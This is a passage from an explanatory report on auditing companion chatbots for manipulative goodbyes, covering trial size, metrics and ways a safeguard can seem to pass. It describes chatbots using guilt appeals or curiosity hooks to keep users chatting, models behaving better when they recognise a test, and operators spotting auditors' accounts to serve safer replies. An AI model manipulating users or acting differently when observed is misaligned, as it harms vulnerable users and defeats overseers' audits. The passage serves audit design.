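The trial has to be large. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,600 people per group, and detecting the 0.06 difference that Kirk and colleagues found in emotional health would take about 4,400. A large operator could recruit that many people, but most academic teams couldn't.

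The researchers must also survey people who quit the app and count them in the group they started in. If "I'll miss you" upsets some users so much that they leave, a survey of only the remaining users would make the message look harmless.

If guilt falls and loneliness doesn't rise, the operator should adopt the second farewell. If loneliness rises, the second farewell is probably too cold. If guilt stays the same, it may come from the rest of the relationship, so the operator should look at what the character says during the day.

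### Passing the test without fixing the fault

A safeguard can eliminate guilt appeals and still make it harder for users to leave. If an operator filters out guilt appeals and the chatbot uses curiosity hooks instead, the operator can report that it has eliminated guilt even though the hooks draw almost five times as many extra messages. Auditors can prevent this by coding every tactic and by measuring how much users engage after saying goodbye, which rises whichever tactic keeps them chatting.

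It is harder to detect when a safeguard has made characters too cold, because coldness improves most of the metrics. If characters become curt, users spend less time in the app after saying goodbye and measured dependence falls, partly because the most attached users leave. Some of them will move to an app whose characters still plead with them to stay. The operator's dashboard would show a healthier group of users even though no individual's health had improved. To detect this, the operator has to ask departing users where they are going and whether the farewells were a reason for leaving. It should also treat a sudden loss of long-term users after an update as a possible failure of the safeguard.

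A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, and cautions that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable outside the tests. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that their models suspected the user was simulated, but they could judge this only from the replies, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

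An operator could produce the same effect even if the model doesn't detect the test. If an auditor's accounts are all new and say goodbye after exactly four messages, the operator's software could detect the pattern and give the model safer instructions for those accounts, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Auditors should use older accounts, chat at irregular hours and make ordinary typing mistakes, then compare the replies they get with replies that real users have donated.

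Developers can also train on a test once it is public. *EUDAIMONIA* keeps 229 longer conversations secret for this reason. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest violation rates on those too, which suggests their progress is real. A farewell audit should publish its method but use new goodbyes in each round.

Failures by user-written characters are the easiest to miss, because auditors tend to pick popular characters, as in the 2025 audit. Suppose popular characters receive 60% of an app's goodbyes and never plead with users to stay, while the rest plead 20% of the time. An audit of popular characters would find no pleading, but the app's true rate would be 8%, or 160,000 manipulative farewells a day on a service with 2 million daily goodbyes. The operator can find these characters by sampling from all of the day's goodbyes, including those to characters that only one person has used. Because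 private characters can be very personal, the operator should ask permission before anyone reads those conversations, and check whether users who refuse differ from those who agree.
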